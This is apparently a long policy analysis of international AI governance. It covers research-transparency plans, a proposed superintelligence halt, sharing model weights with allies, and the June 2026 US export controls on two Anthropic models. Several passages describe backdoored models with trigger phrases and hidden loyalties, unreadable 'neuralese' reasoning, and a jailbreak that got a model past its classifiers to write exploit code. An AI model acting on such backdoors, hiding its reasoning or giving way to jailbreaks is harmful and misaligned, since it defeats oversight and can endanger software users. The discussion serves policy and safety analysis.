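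METR's experience supports this. A METR staff member writing on Planned Obsolescence describes months of work on a report about the risk that companies might lose control of their AI systems. METR had to justify in advance how each question bore on that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the replies. For months, only a small team inside METR could discuss what it had learned, because the companies had the right to redact it. When the team could discuss it more widely, colleagues raised many considerations it had missed. This is one organisation's account, but the writer isn't arguing from self-interest, since METR would lose much of its privileged position if everyone could see what it sees.

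Publication would also let many more people work on alignment. In 2026 most researchers with the right skills work outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models from the inside. Under Plan A they could rent time on the campus to do so.

The team's argument about racing is weaker. Its example is "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. Many researchers think this would be a loss for safety, yet each company has a reason to explore it in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company would see any rival's attempt at once and could expect no lasting advantage from its own, so it could leave neuralese alone. But even a short advantage may be worth having, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the argument leaves out the benefits of moving first. Another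 commenter pointed out that freedom to publish attracts talented researchers, which could speed research up, much as Bostrom suggested. According to that commenter, a member of the team conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, publication on its own could even make the leader less careful by narrowing its lead.

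The last large benefit is protection against hidden loyalties. A company or government could secretly train a model to favour its own interests, and armies and ministries might come to depend on that model. The team thinks a public record of training would almost eliminate this threat. That seems too strong, because Plan A keeps significant fractions of the training data in the opaque database, and a loyalty could easily be planted there. Outsiders could still test the finished model and look for suspicious code, which would make the deception harder. But companies would have the most reason to compete over the data they are allowed to keep secret.

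### Algorithms that nobody can recall

The most serious objection in the discussion of Plan A comes from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Controlling giant data centres would then achieve very little, and the method would already be public under Plan A. The commenter would rather punish the spread of advanced AI research, as governments do with nuclear weapons design, and have the United States and China admit each other's officials to their laboratories.

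The team concedes in its scenario that a new paradigm would go straight to any secret project and that nobody could undo this. Another commenter gave a better answer: if both governments station officials in each other's laboratories, both will learn the dangerous method anyway, and each could then run it secretly. Restricting publication would keep the method from terrorists and smaller states, but not from the two governments most able to use it. The first commenter accepted that this would still be very bad and valued the secrecy mainly for the delay. How much this matters depends on how likely such a breakthrough is. A third participant doubted that one was likely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

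A more immediate problem is that someone could use newly published training methods to make an existing open-weight model considerably more dangerous, without stealing anything from a guarded campus. The only reply to this objection was noncommittal. The objection needs an answer because Plan A's security for new weights doesn't cover weights that are already public.

Publication also conflicts with the plan's aim of keeping progress reversible, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't withdraw a published algorithm. If the deal failed after several years of publication, dozens of laboratories might be close to superintelligence, up from two or three. This spread is meant to protect against monopoly, but it makes a failed deal more dangerous.

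One critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much, and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model more capable, and they write to the American regulator, which has 200 employees and a long backlog of other complaints. By the time officials from the two countries have talked, several companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that it makes models more deceptive, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give up something they are all using. The critic expected this kind of regulation to slow progress by no more than half, which corresponds to the middle row of the table above, and preferred to control chips because inspectors can count them. The plan's greatest weakness is that every rival can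 copy a dangerous technique as soon as it is published, while a ban has to be negotiated.

The team itself adds that companies might avoid experiments that could make them look bad, such as tests for deceptive behaviour, because they could no longer hide the results. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and a few others would see those results. The team calls this an incentive for "safety theater". Avoiding such experiments would reduce the evidence that publication is supposed to provide.

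### Who would agree to it?

The METR staff member would welcome total research transparency but calls it "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited arrangement in which outside auditors work inside the companies temporarily. METR has tried this with a single employee, who spent three weeks unable to tell even his manager how the exercise was going.

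Plan A sets aside much of this resistance by assuming that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the plan a wish-list and asked which American leader could make such a deal, given that only Nixon could have opened relations with China. The assumption is fair in a recommendation, since any plan describes what people should do, but it is little help in predicting whether they will do it.

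Another difficulty is whether China's leaders would agree. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the plan treats "China" as a single actor, although a deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might weaken the party leaders who would have to sign it. The reply was that those leaders are on course to lose the race for superintelligence, which could cost them their power or their lives. That gives them a strong reason to want American research slowed and published. It is less clear that they would open their own laboratories to the world. Under Bohr's proposal, too, opening up would have required more of the more secretive state.

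### MIRI's alternative: stop the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes nearly the opposite treatment of algorithms. It would prohibit the research that Plan A would publish, at least where that research leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. As in Plan A, governments would locate AI chips, gather them in monitored sites and track new ones.

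The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the upper limit. People could still use existing models.

A limit on computing power can't work for long by itself. At the threefold yearly progress that RAND reports, in five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues therefore have to restrict research as well, enforcing this with legal prohibitions, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. This is the hardest part of their draft to police, because two people can make progress on an algorithm at a whiteboard. A ban also gives offenders a reason to hide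 their work, whereas Plan A's monitors would start from a public record and look for what is missing from it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian rule, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections and hurt industry and financial markets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Still, they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and see no other adequate way to prevent extinction.

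Replying to the commenter who wanted to restrict publication, Kokotajlo said that limits on researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. His team's scenario includes a shutdown, called Plan S, which the team says might be better than Plan A. The team mainly worries that any deal will eventually break down, so it thinks the world should use the time while a deal holds to make alignment progress with capable AI. MIRI's draft is safer than Plan A if an efficient new algorithm could make superintelligence cheap to build, because Plan A would publish that algorithm to the world. The case for Plan A is stronger if progress continues to require enormous numbers of chips and outsiders would find dangerous mistakes that auditors miss.

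### Publishing only the safety methods

A much smaller proposal needs no treaty. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, while keeping their other AI research secret. If the United States finds a better way to detect a deceptive model and classifies it, China's models remain as dangerous as before. Publishing the method makes both countries safer, because an AI that escapes Chinese control threatens Americans too.

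The essay claims that publishing alignment methods gives up no strategic advantage, because they don't help anyone train a bigger model. But it concedes that alignment research overlaps with research that makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. The essay would freely publish tools that mainly serve safety, remove sensitive details from mixed methods where possible, and otherwise accept a small loss of advantage. This is a reasonable compromise, but the loss may not always be small. A company can't get much work out of an AI it can't trust to work unsupervised, so a method that makes the AI trustworthy could be worth a great deal to a rival.

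The essay acknowledges that states wouldn't publish voluntarily, so legislatures would have to compel them, and an independent authority would decide which methods count as alignment. Officials would have a strong incentive to tell that authority that their best work was capabilities research. A legislature could still start with civilian laboratories, without waiting for other countries. The public would get usable safety tools but wouldn't learn how any particular model had been trained, so it couldn't check the model for hidden loyalties or examine most of its safety case.

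## How could code or weights be shared with allies only, and what stands in the way?

Publishing frontier AI research helps a government's enemies as well as its friends. The government could instead share code or weights only with chosen allies. The main plans for AI coalitions are more cautious. They offer allies joint testing, votes or services, and none is designed to give every partner its own working copy of a frontier model.

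### What the coalition plans offer

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues propose a small circle of countries for defence work and a larger one for trade. The small circle would grow out of the British and American AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test new models before release. Its members would study what hostile states or terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, partly by building dangerous models themselves, and would develop countermeasures. They would work with AI companies' models and pool what they learned. The companies would keep their intellectual property, and an intermediary would protect it from competitors. Zelikow and colleagues want members that are "ready, willing, and able", and advise against automatically admitting the whole Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New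 Zealand).

A broader option is a suppliers' group for computing power, modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. In one version, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe AI systems with states that agreed to regulate their own AI activities, and might enforce the deal by restricting chip exports. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is worth considering but take no position on it, because governments haven't yet settled their own relations with AI companies.

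Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose proposal for a secretive race to superintelligence Wenger rejected, outlined a similar two-tier arrangement in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies would join the United States in building superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would receive peaceful benefits and a promise that the allies wouldn't attack them with the technology. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner sketches a bargain between governments but doesn't specify which partners would hold the weights.

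Plans for a jointly owned project are more detailed. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, uses Intelsat as a model. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.) Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service. They got a return on their money, free access to all inventions and technical data, and a share of the contracts in proportion to their investment if their firms' prices and quality were competitive. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system.

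The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone but chose to work with partners, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%, though fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. In return for this quick and favourable deal, it promised to renegotiate later. The new terms of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%, and COMSAT, the US company that managed the system, began to hand over management.

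Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing technical knowledge within a commercial project, but a weaker one for sharing AI weights, because armed forces built separate satellite systems, whereas anyone who receives a general-purpose model's weights also receives its military abilities. Hadshar acknowledges that AI has more important military uses, and adds that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites.

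Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat idea into draft treaty terms, while warning that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes and four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the models. Members would share the profits and could buy advanced chips, but would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Other countries that respected this limit would get cheap, restricted hosted access, a share of the equity and a promise that the project's AI would not violate their sovereignty.

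The founding countries would hold the weights only in encrypted parts, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought intends these two measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded.

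The voting rules protect the allies less than they appear to. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing weights or deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. But companies could buy equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% on offer to outsiders, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The allies' only protection would then be the requirement that six founders consent. The allies could never release the weights against American wishes, because they could not outvote the United States.

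### The F-35 and its source code

The F-35 fighter is a precedent for allies asking for the source code of a weapon they helped to pay for. Eight countries helped to finance the aircraft, which Lockheed Martin builds. Its onboard software, which Reuters put at 8 million lines of code, controls everything from the radar to the release of weapons. An ally without the source code can fly the jet but depends on the Americans to change how it works.

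Britain had committed $2 billion, more than any other partner, and wanted to make urgent upgrades based on its own combat experience. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that Britain might leave the programme if the Americans withheld things like the software code. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that Australian officials made the same demand for the technology needed to operate and maintain the aircraft.

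President Bush and Prime Minister Blair appeared to settle the matter in May. Their joint statement, quoted by FlightGlobal, said Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 so that it "retains operational sovereignty over the aircraft". The quoted sentence doesn't mention source code. In July officials signed a statement of principles that left the handling of particular technologies to classified annexes, Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* reported. In December the House of Commons Defence Committee, still uneasy, urged the ministry to put most of its effort into a "Plan B" aircraft if Britain didn't receive the guarantees by the end of the year, according to FlightGlobal. Drayson signed up to the next phase on 12 December, saying he had the necessary assurances.

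In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran international affairs for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) programme at the Pentagon, told Reuters that no partner would get the jet's source code. The British defence ministry replied that it still expected to receive "the JSF data needed" for operational sovereignty, which Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes* took to mean the code itself. Both governments could claim to be keeping their 2006 agreement because they had never publicly defined what it covered. *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) found that Britain, Italy and Japan still lacked full access to the code.

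The Pentagon offered its partners a way to reprogram the F-35 without the source code. Each jet carries a mission data file, which helps the pilot recognise and counter threats in an area. According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, a page from the American unit in charge, 40 British and 20 Australian military staff write and test these files in an American laboratory alongside 30 Americans. The foreign governments pay the whole cost. US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve some tasks for US citizens. Within those limits, Italy completed its first file on its own, according to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*.

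Israel got better terms. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, describes it as the only country known to have won the right to install its own software on the jet and to operate outside the American support network. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lockheed Martin F-35 “Adir”* page says that Israel may not alter the F-35's code. These accounts can both be true, because software can be added without altering the existing code. In Defense News' *Israel Seeks Greater Autonomy for F-35 Fighter Force* (2016), an Israeli manufacturer described the country's command and communications system as sitting on top of the central system like an app on a phone, without changing anything in the aircraft. Israel still pays Lockheed for deeper changes. Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel’s F-35I Adir* reports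 an $11.4 million contract for such work, due to finish by March 2030.

An ally could have a similar arrangement for AI, with its own harness, tools and secret documents around a model whose weights it never sees. It would control much of what the system did but still depend on the owner for the model.

The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Reuters had named eight partners in 2009, while the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) lists seven that share the development costs. If Turkey had received the source code in 2009, the United States would have had no way to get it back, so the American refusal to share it looks wiser in hindsight.

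### Britain's share in the atomic bomb

Zelikow and colleagues compare the choice of partners for AI defence with the long argument over sharing nuclear knowledge. In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in working out that a bomb was practical. By the end of 1942 the American project was far larger, and its managers had begun to restrict what they told the British.

Churchill and Roosevelt repaired their atomic partnership at Quebec in August 1943. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to pass information to third parties unless both agreed. Churchill accepted that the President would decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could exchange information fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of the big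 production plants required special arrangements. Even at its closest, then, the alliance limited sharing according to the topic and who needed the information. A British team moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and its members came home knowing a good deal about how to make one.

Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed in 1944 to continue their atomic collaboration after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime promises when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which barred the transfer of weapons information to any other country, including Britain. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The cut-off made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build but did not prevent it, largely because British scientists remembered what they had learned.

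Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on British vetting. This is the classic case of a secret leaking through an ally, but the American physicist Theodore Hall was also passing information from Los Alamos to the Soviets. Excluding Britain altogether would have stopped only one of these leaks.

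Congress relaxed the law in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended Act allowed the United States to share weapon designs with an ally that had made substantial progress of its own, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July, which is still in force, and Britain was soon building a warhead adapted from an American design. France and West Germany were harder cases. Zelikow and colleagues recount that the Eisenhower administration moved towards wider nuclear sharing and the Kennedy administration retreated from it.

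The United States shared the most nuclear information with Britain when keeping it secret had the least security benefit. If it treated AI the same way, it would share its best methods with allies that already had strong laboratories, which are the allies that need them least. An ally would also be right to ask whether a president's promise to share binds Congress.

### Obstacles to giving allies a copy

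Frontier models belong to companies, unlike the atomic bomb, which belonged to the American government, so a government may not have the rights it needs to share them. Public funding doesn't always remove this obstacle. Host (2019) reported that a dispute between the Pentagon and Lockheed over the rights to nine algorithms was holding up a simulation that the F-35 needed before full production could begin. If the Pentagon couldn't easily use code for an aircraft it had commissioned, giving allies a model that investors had paid for would be harder still. Zelikow and colleagues point to the Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel firms to take part in defence work, but they prefer partnerships in which the companies can prosper. Forethought's project would avoid the problem because it would own whatever it paid for from the start. Whether existing law lets a government order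 or forbid the transfer of a model is a separate question.

Secrecy rules hinder sharing even between governments that want it. Zelikow and colleagues expect American arms-export regulations to obstruct multinational work, and note that the companies' best engineers come from many countries. They therefore favour leaving the civilian institutes in the lead. If a government fine-tunes a model on classified data, the new weights may reproduce some of that data, so an ally that could have received the original model may not be allowed the fine-tuned version.

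An ally might also pass its copy on. The Quebec Agreement required consent before sharing information with third parties, and a modern treaty could do the same, but Turkey's case shows that a partner's loyalties can change while it still has the copy. An owner could give each recipient slightly different weights so that it could trace a leaked file to its source. This might deter a government that valued the partnership, but it wouldn't recover the file, and a thief could make the mark harder to detect by training the model further.

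Many recipients would have trouble running what they received, though small-scale use would require few chips. The 1.4-terabyte model used earlier to test Plan A's upload limit would fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. An allied ministry could buy three servers of eight chips and run a copy for a small team of analysts. It would need far more chips to serve a whole government, and thousands of times more to train its own frontier model with shared code. An ally short of chips would therefore get more use from weights than from training code, but weights are also what an owner most fears losing.

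Allies also worry that shared code or weights may contain a hidden control. There has been a similar rumour that the United States can disable foreign F-35s remotely. Trevithick writes that no evidence has ever supported it, and that the Americans wouldn't need such a switch. The jets depend on American parts and maintenance and would soon be grounded without them. A Dutch defence official said in February 2026 that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like a phone, but its operators would still need American spare parts.

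Weights don't need spare parts, so a private copy would free an ally from this kind of pressure for as long as its chips lasted. But the model's developer could build control into the weights themselves. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes backdoors, already feasible, that make a model behave normally until it meets a trigger phrase and then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The paper also warns of hidden loyalties that need no trigger, but says current models aren't yet capable of the scheming these would require.

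### The chance that somebody leaks

A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could hardly prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Forethought concedes that a project with more participants could be harder to secure than one run by the US government alone, but expects government involvement to make it more secure than private companies are. Zelikow and colleagues think only a few governments may be able to take the necessary precautions.

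The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in any year, a figure invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real one. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the weights safe for a year is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
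|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 9 (as many as Forethought's founders) | 17% | 60% |
| 19 (as many as the governments buying F-35s) | 32% | 85% |
| 32 (as many as NATO has members) | 48% | 96% |

Real recipients would not be equally careful. Suppose that 31 of the 32 each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year and the last has a 33% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is 51%, about the same as before. But leaving out the riskiest country would reduce that chance to 27%, whereas if all 32 were equally risky, leaving one out would lower it by only about a percentage point. An owner should therefore worry more about its weakest partner than about the number of partners, especially because a capable spy will look for the weakest one.

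Leaks would not be independent either. Allies buy the same security software and use the same cloud companies, so one flaw may expose several of them at once. For a given risk per country, this makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the table suggests. If a single shared flaw caused every leak, 32 recipients would be no more likely to lose the weights in a given year than one would. The lower chance is somewhat reassuring because one leak of the weights does nearly as much damage as ten. But staff who move between allied laboratories, or a spy who gets into one and learns how the others are guarded, could raise every country's risk at the same time.

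The table also leaves out the risk that the owner could lose the weights itself. A Pentagon advisory board alleged in a 2013 report that Chinese cyberattacks had reached data on dozens of American programmes, including the F-35, according to Newswav's *What to know about the F-35 fighter jet Trump just sold*. If the owner already runs a 5% yearly risk, adding five recipients at 2% each raises the total to about 14%. Sharing is responsible only for the extra nine percentage points, which matter less the worse the owner's own security is.

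### What an ally can check without a free copy

Governments and companies have several ways to reassure a customer without giving away what they want to protect. Since 2003, Microsoft's Government Security Program has let approved governments read the source code of Windows and other products under controlled conditions. It later added centres where visitors can examine the code but not take it away. A government can check the code for back doors and weak encryption, but it must still verify that the software on its own computers was built from the code it read.

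Britain ran into this difficulty with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined its products. A board led by British security officials later oversaw the centre. Although the inspectors had years to study the source code, the board reported in 2018 that it couldn't be confident this was exactly the code Huawei had used to build the software running in British networks. Huawei's build process was too untidy for the inspectors to repeat it reliably and compare the results.

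The gap is wider with AI. An inspector can find a hidden network connection or shutdown command by reading the inference code, but can't establish how the trained model will behave from either that code or the training code. A backdoor of the kind *AI Integrity* describes could come from a few doctored examples in the training data. Rebuilding the product as a check was already hard with Huawei's software, and it is impractical for an AI model because it means repeating the training run.

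An allied institute can test a model's behaviour directly without holding the weights, and so learn how much the model would help an intruder or how easily users can get around its safeguards. Zelikow and colleagues report that by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes were working under a joint memorandum and had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. Test results apply only to the version tested, so the institute also needs some assurance that the company later supplies the same one. A digital fingerprint of the weights file, calculated on the owner's machines while the ally watches, would provide that assurance.

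Tests can't rule out a secret trigger. If the trigger is any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about ten million years to try them all. Researchers can search more cleverly by studying the model's internal activity, but this requires access to the weights, at least inside a room the owner controls.

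Escrow is meant to protect an ally from being cut off. The owner deposits the code or weights with a third party, the escrow agent, who releases them to the ally if an agreed event occurs, such as the owner going bankrupt or withdrawing the service. Before relying on the deposit, the ally should have the escrow agent run the model to confirm that the files are complete and match the version in use. It should also insist on regular updates, because last year's model may be a poor replacement. The US government could order an escrow agent in the United States not to release the weights, but depositing them with one abroad means exporting them at the outset.

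Forethought's encrypted weights are a kind of escrow in which no single agent holds the key. To divide the key among nine founders, cryptographers can choose a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. Six allies with the encrypted file could therefore unlock it without the United States, although the treaty's voting rules would forbid them to release it. Four founders could block the other five by withholding their points. But the scheme protects the weights only in storage. A data centre must decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls its machines at that moment may be able to copy them.

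Installing a model on an ally's isolated network comes closest to giving the ally a free copy. In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models were installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the laboratory uses for classified work. This shows that a company will let its weights leave its own data centres for a sufficiently secure customer, but Los Alamos belongs to the US Department of Energy, and the company or the American government might not do the same for a foreign customer. An ally with such an installation could check that no information left the network, test the model on its own secrets and record everything the model did. If it had access to the weights, it could also examine the model's internals for hidden behaviour, though it might not find it.

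An owner that gave an ally an isolated copy could no longer watch for misuse or correct a fault without the ally's cooperation. OpenAI insisted on keeping these abilities in its cloud-only contract with the Department of War. A compromise would be to put sealed machines on the ally's territory and have the owner renew the decryption key every month, but the owner could then stop ordinary use as well as misuse by withholding the key. When the United States briefly cut off foreign access to two leading models in June 2026, an ally with its own isolated copy could have kept working, while one with sealed machines could have done so only until the key expired.

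## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to its strongest models?

In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models in the world. Their developer, Anthropic, responded by disabling both for everyone. Foreign customers had only hosted access. The weights of the leading American models stay in the United States, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Neither Anthropic nor the government had offered allies the source code or the weights, so allies had no copy to fall back on.

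### Who could use Mythos before the ban

Anthropic had restricted its strongest model since April, when it gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to give trusted organisations time to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, were the core members, and another 40 unnamed organisations received access.

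Allies got very unequal access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in April. Politico spoke to officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. It hadn't been able to test the model. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had refused EU regulators access. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

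On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models before anyone else. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a voluntary review of up to 30 days and notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licence. Ten days later, the government used a separate measure to impose a compulsory licence on Anthropic.

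### The ban and how it ended

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

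On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter to Anthropic covered any foreign person anywhere, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. American law already treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

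Another law firm's account, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Checking who logs in wouldn't have been enough to comply, because a company's sales software might automatically send requests to Fable on behalf of a colleague in another country, and that could also count as an export.

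The department cited two legal grounds: its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. A report from Amazon researchers prompted the cutoff. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

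Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that if regulators applied the standard used to recall its product, which had hundreds of millions of users, to every developer, almost all new releases would halt. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

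The company ran these tests itself and had a lot of business at stake, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the tests. If the results are right, the jailbreak's marginal risk, meaning what it added to the abilities people already had, was close to zero. The government could still reasonably worry about the next jailbreak. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of Fable's hacking abilities, but that somebody probably would eventually. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, a universal jailbreak would give the public something close to Mythos.

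On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The more dangerous model came back first because officials could name everyone who would have it, while the safer public version remained unavailable.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic published its own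 list of commitments:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

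The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that the department had the power to issue the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. By 30 June a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Whether a government may stop people from publishing code or weights is a separate legal question.

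The government also limited access to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, that month, without an export order. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. It called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. The limits applied to Americans as well as foreigners, but a foreign customer that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI for more reliable access would have found that the same government had restricted its new supplier's best model too.

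### How allies were treated and how they answered

Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos when the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for them and for more American organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the company and the administration were continuing with Glasswing, which Anthropic had earlier said would expand to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

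Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told Axios that the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on technology, which would probably include frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said European legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set controls, so that everyone applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

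In late June, while the ban still denied them the best American models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of critical minerals and the other things AI depends on. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, which also builds AI models, told Axios that the governments' thinking was to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and build without them where they couldn't.

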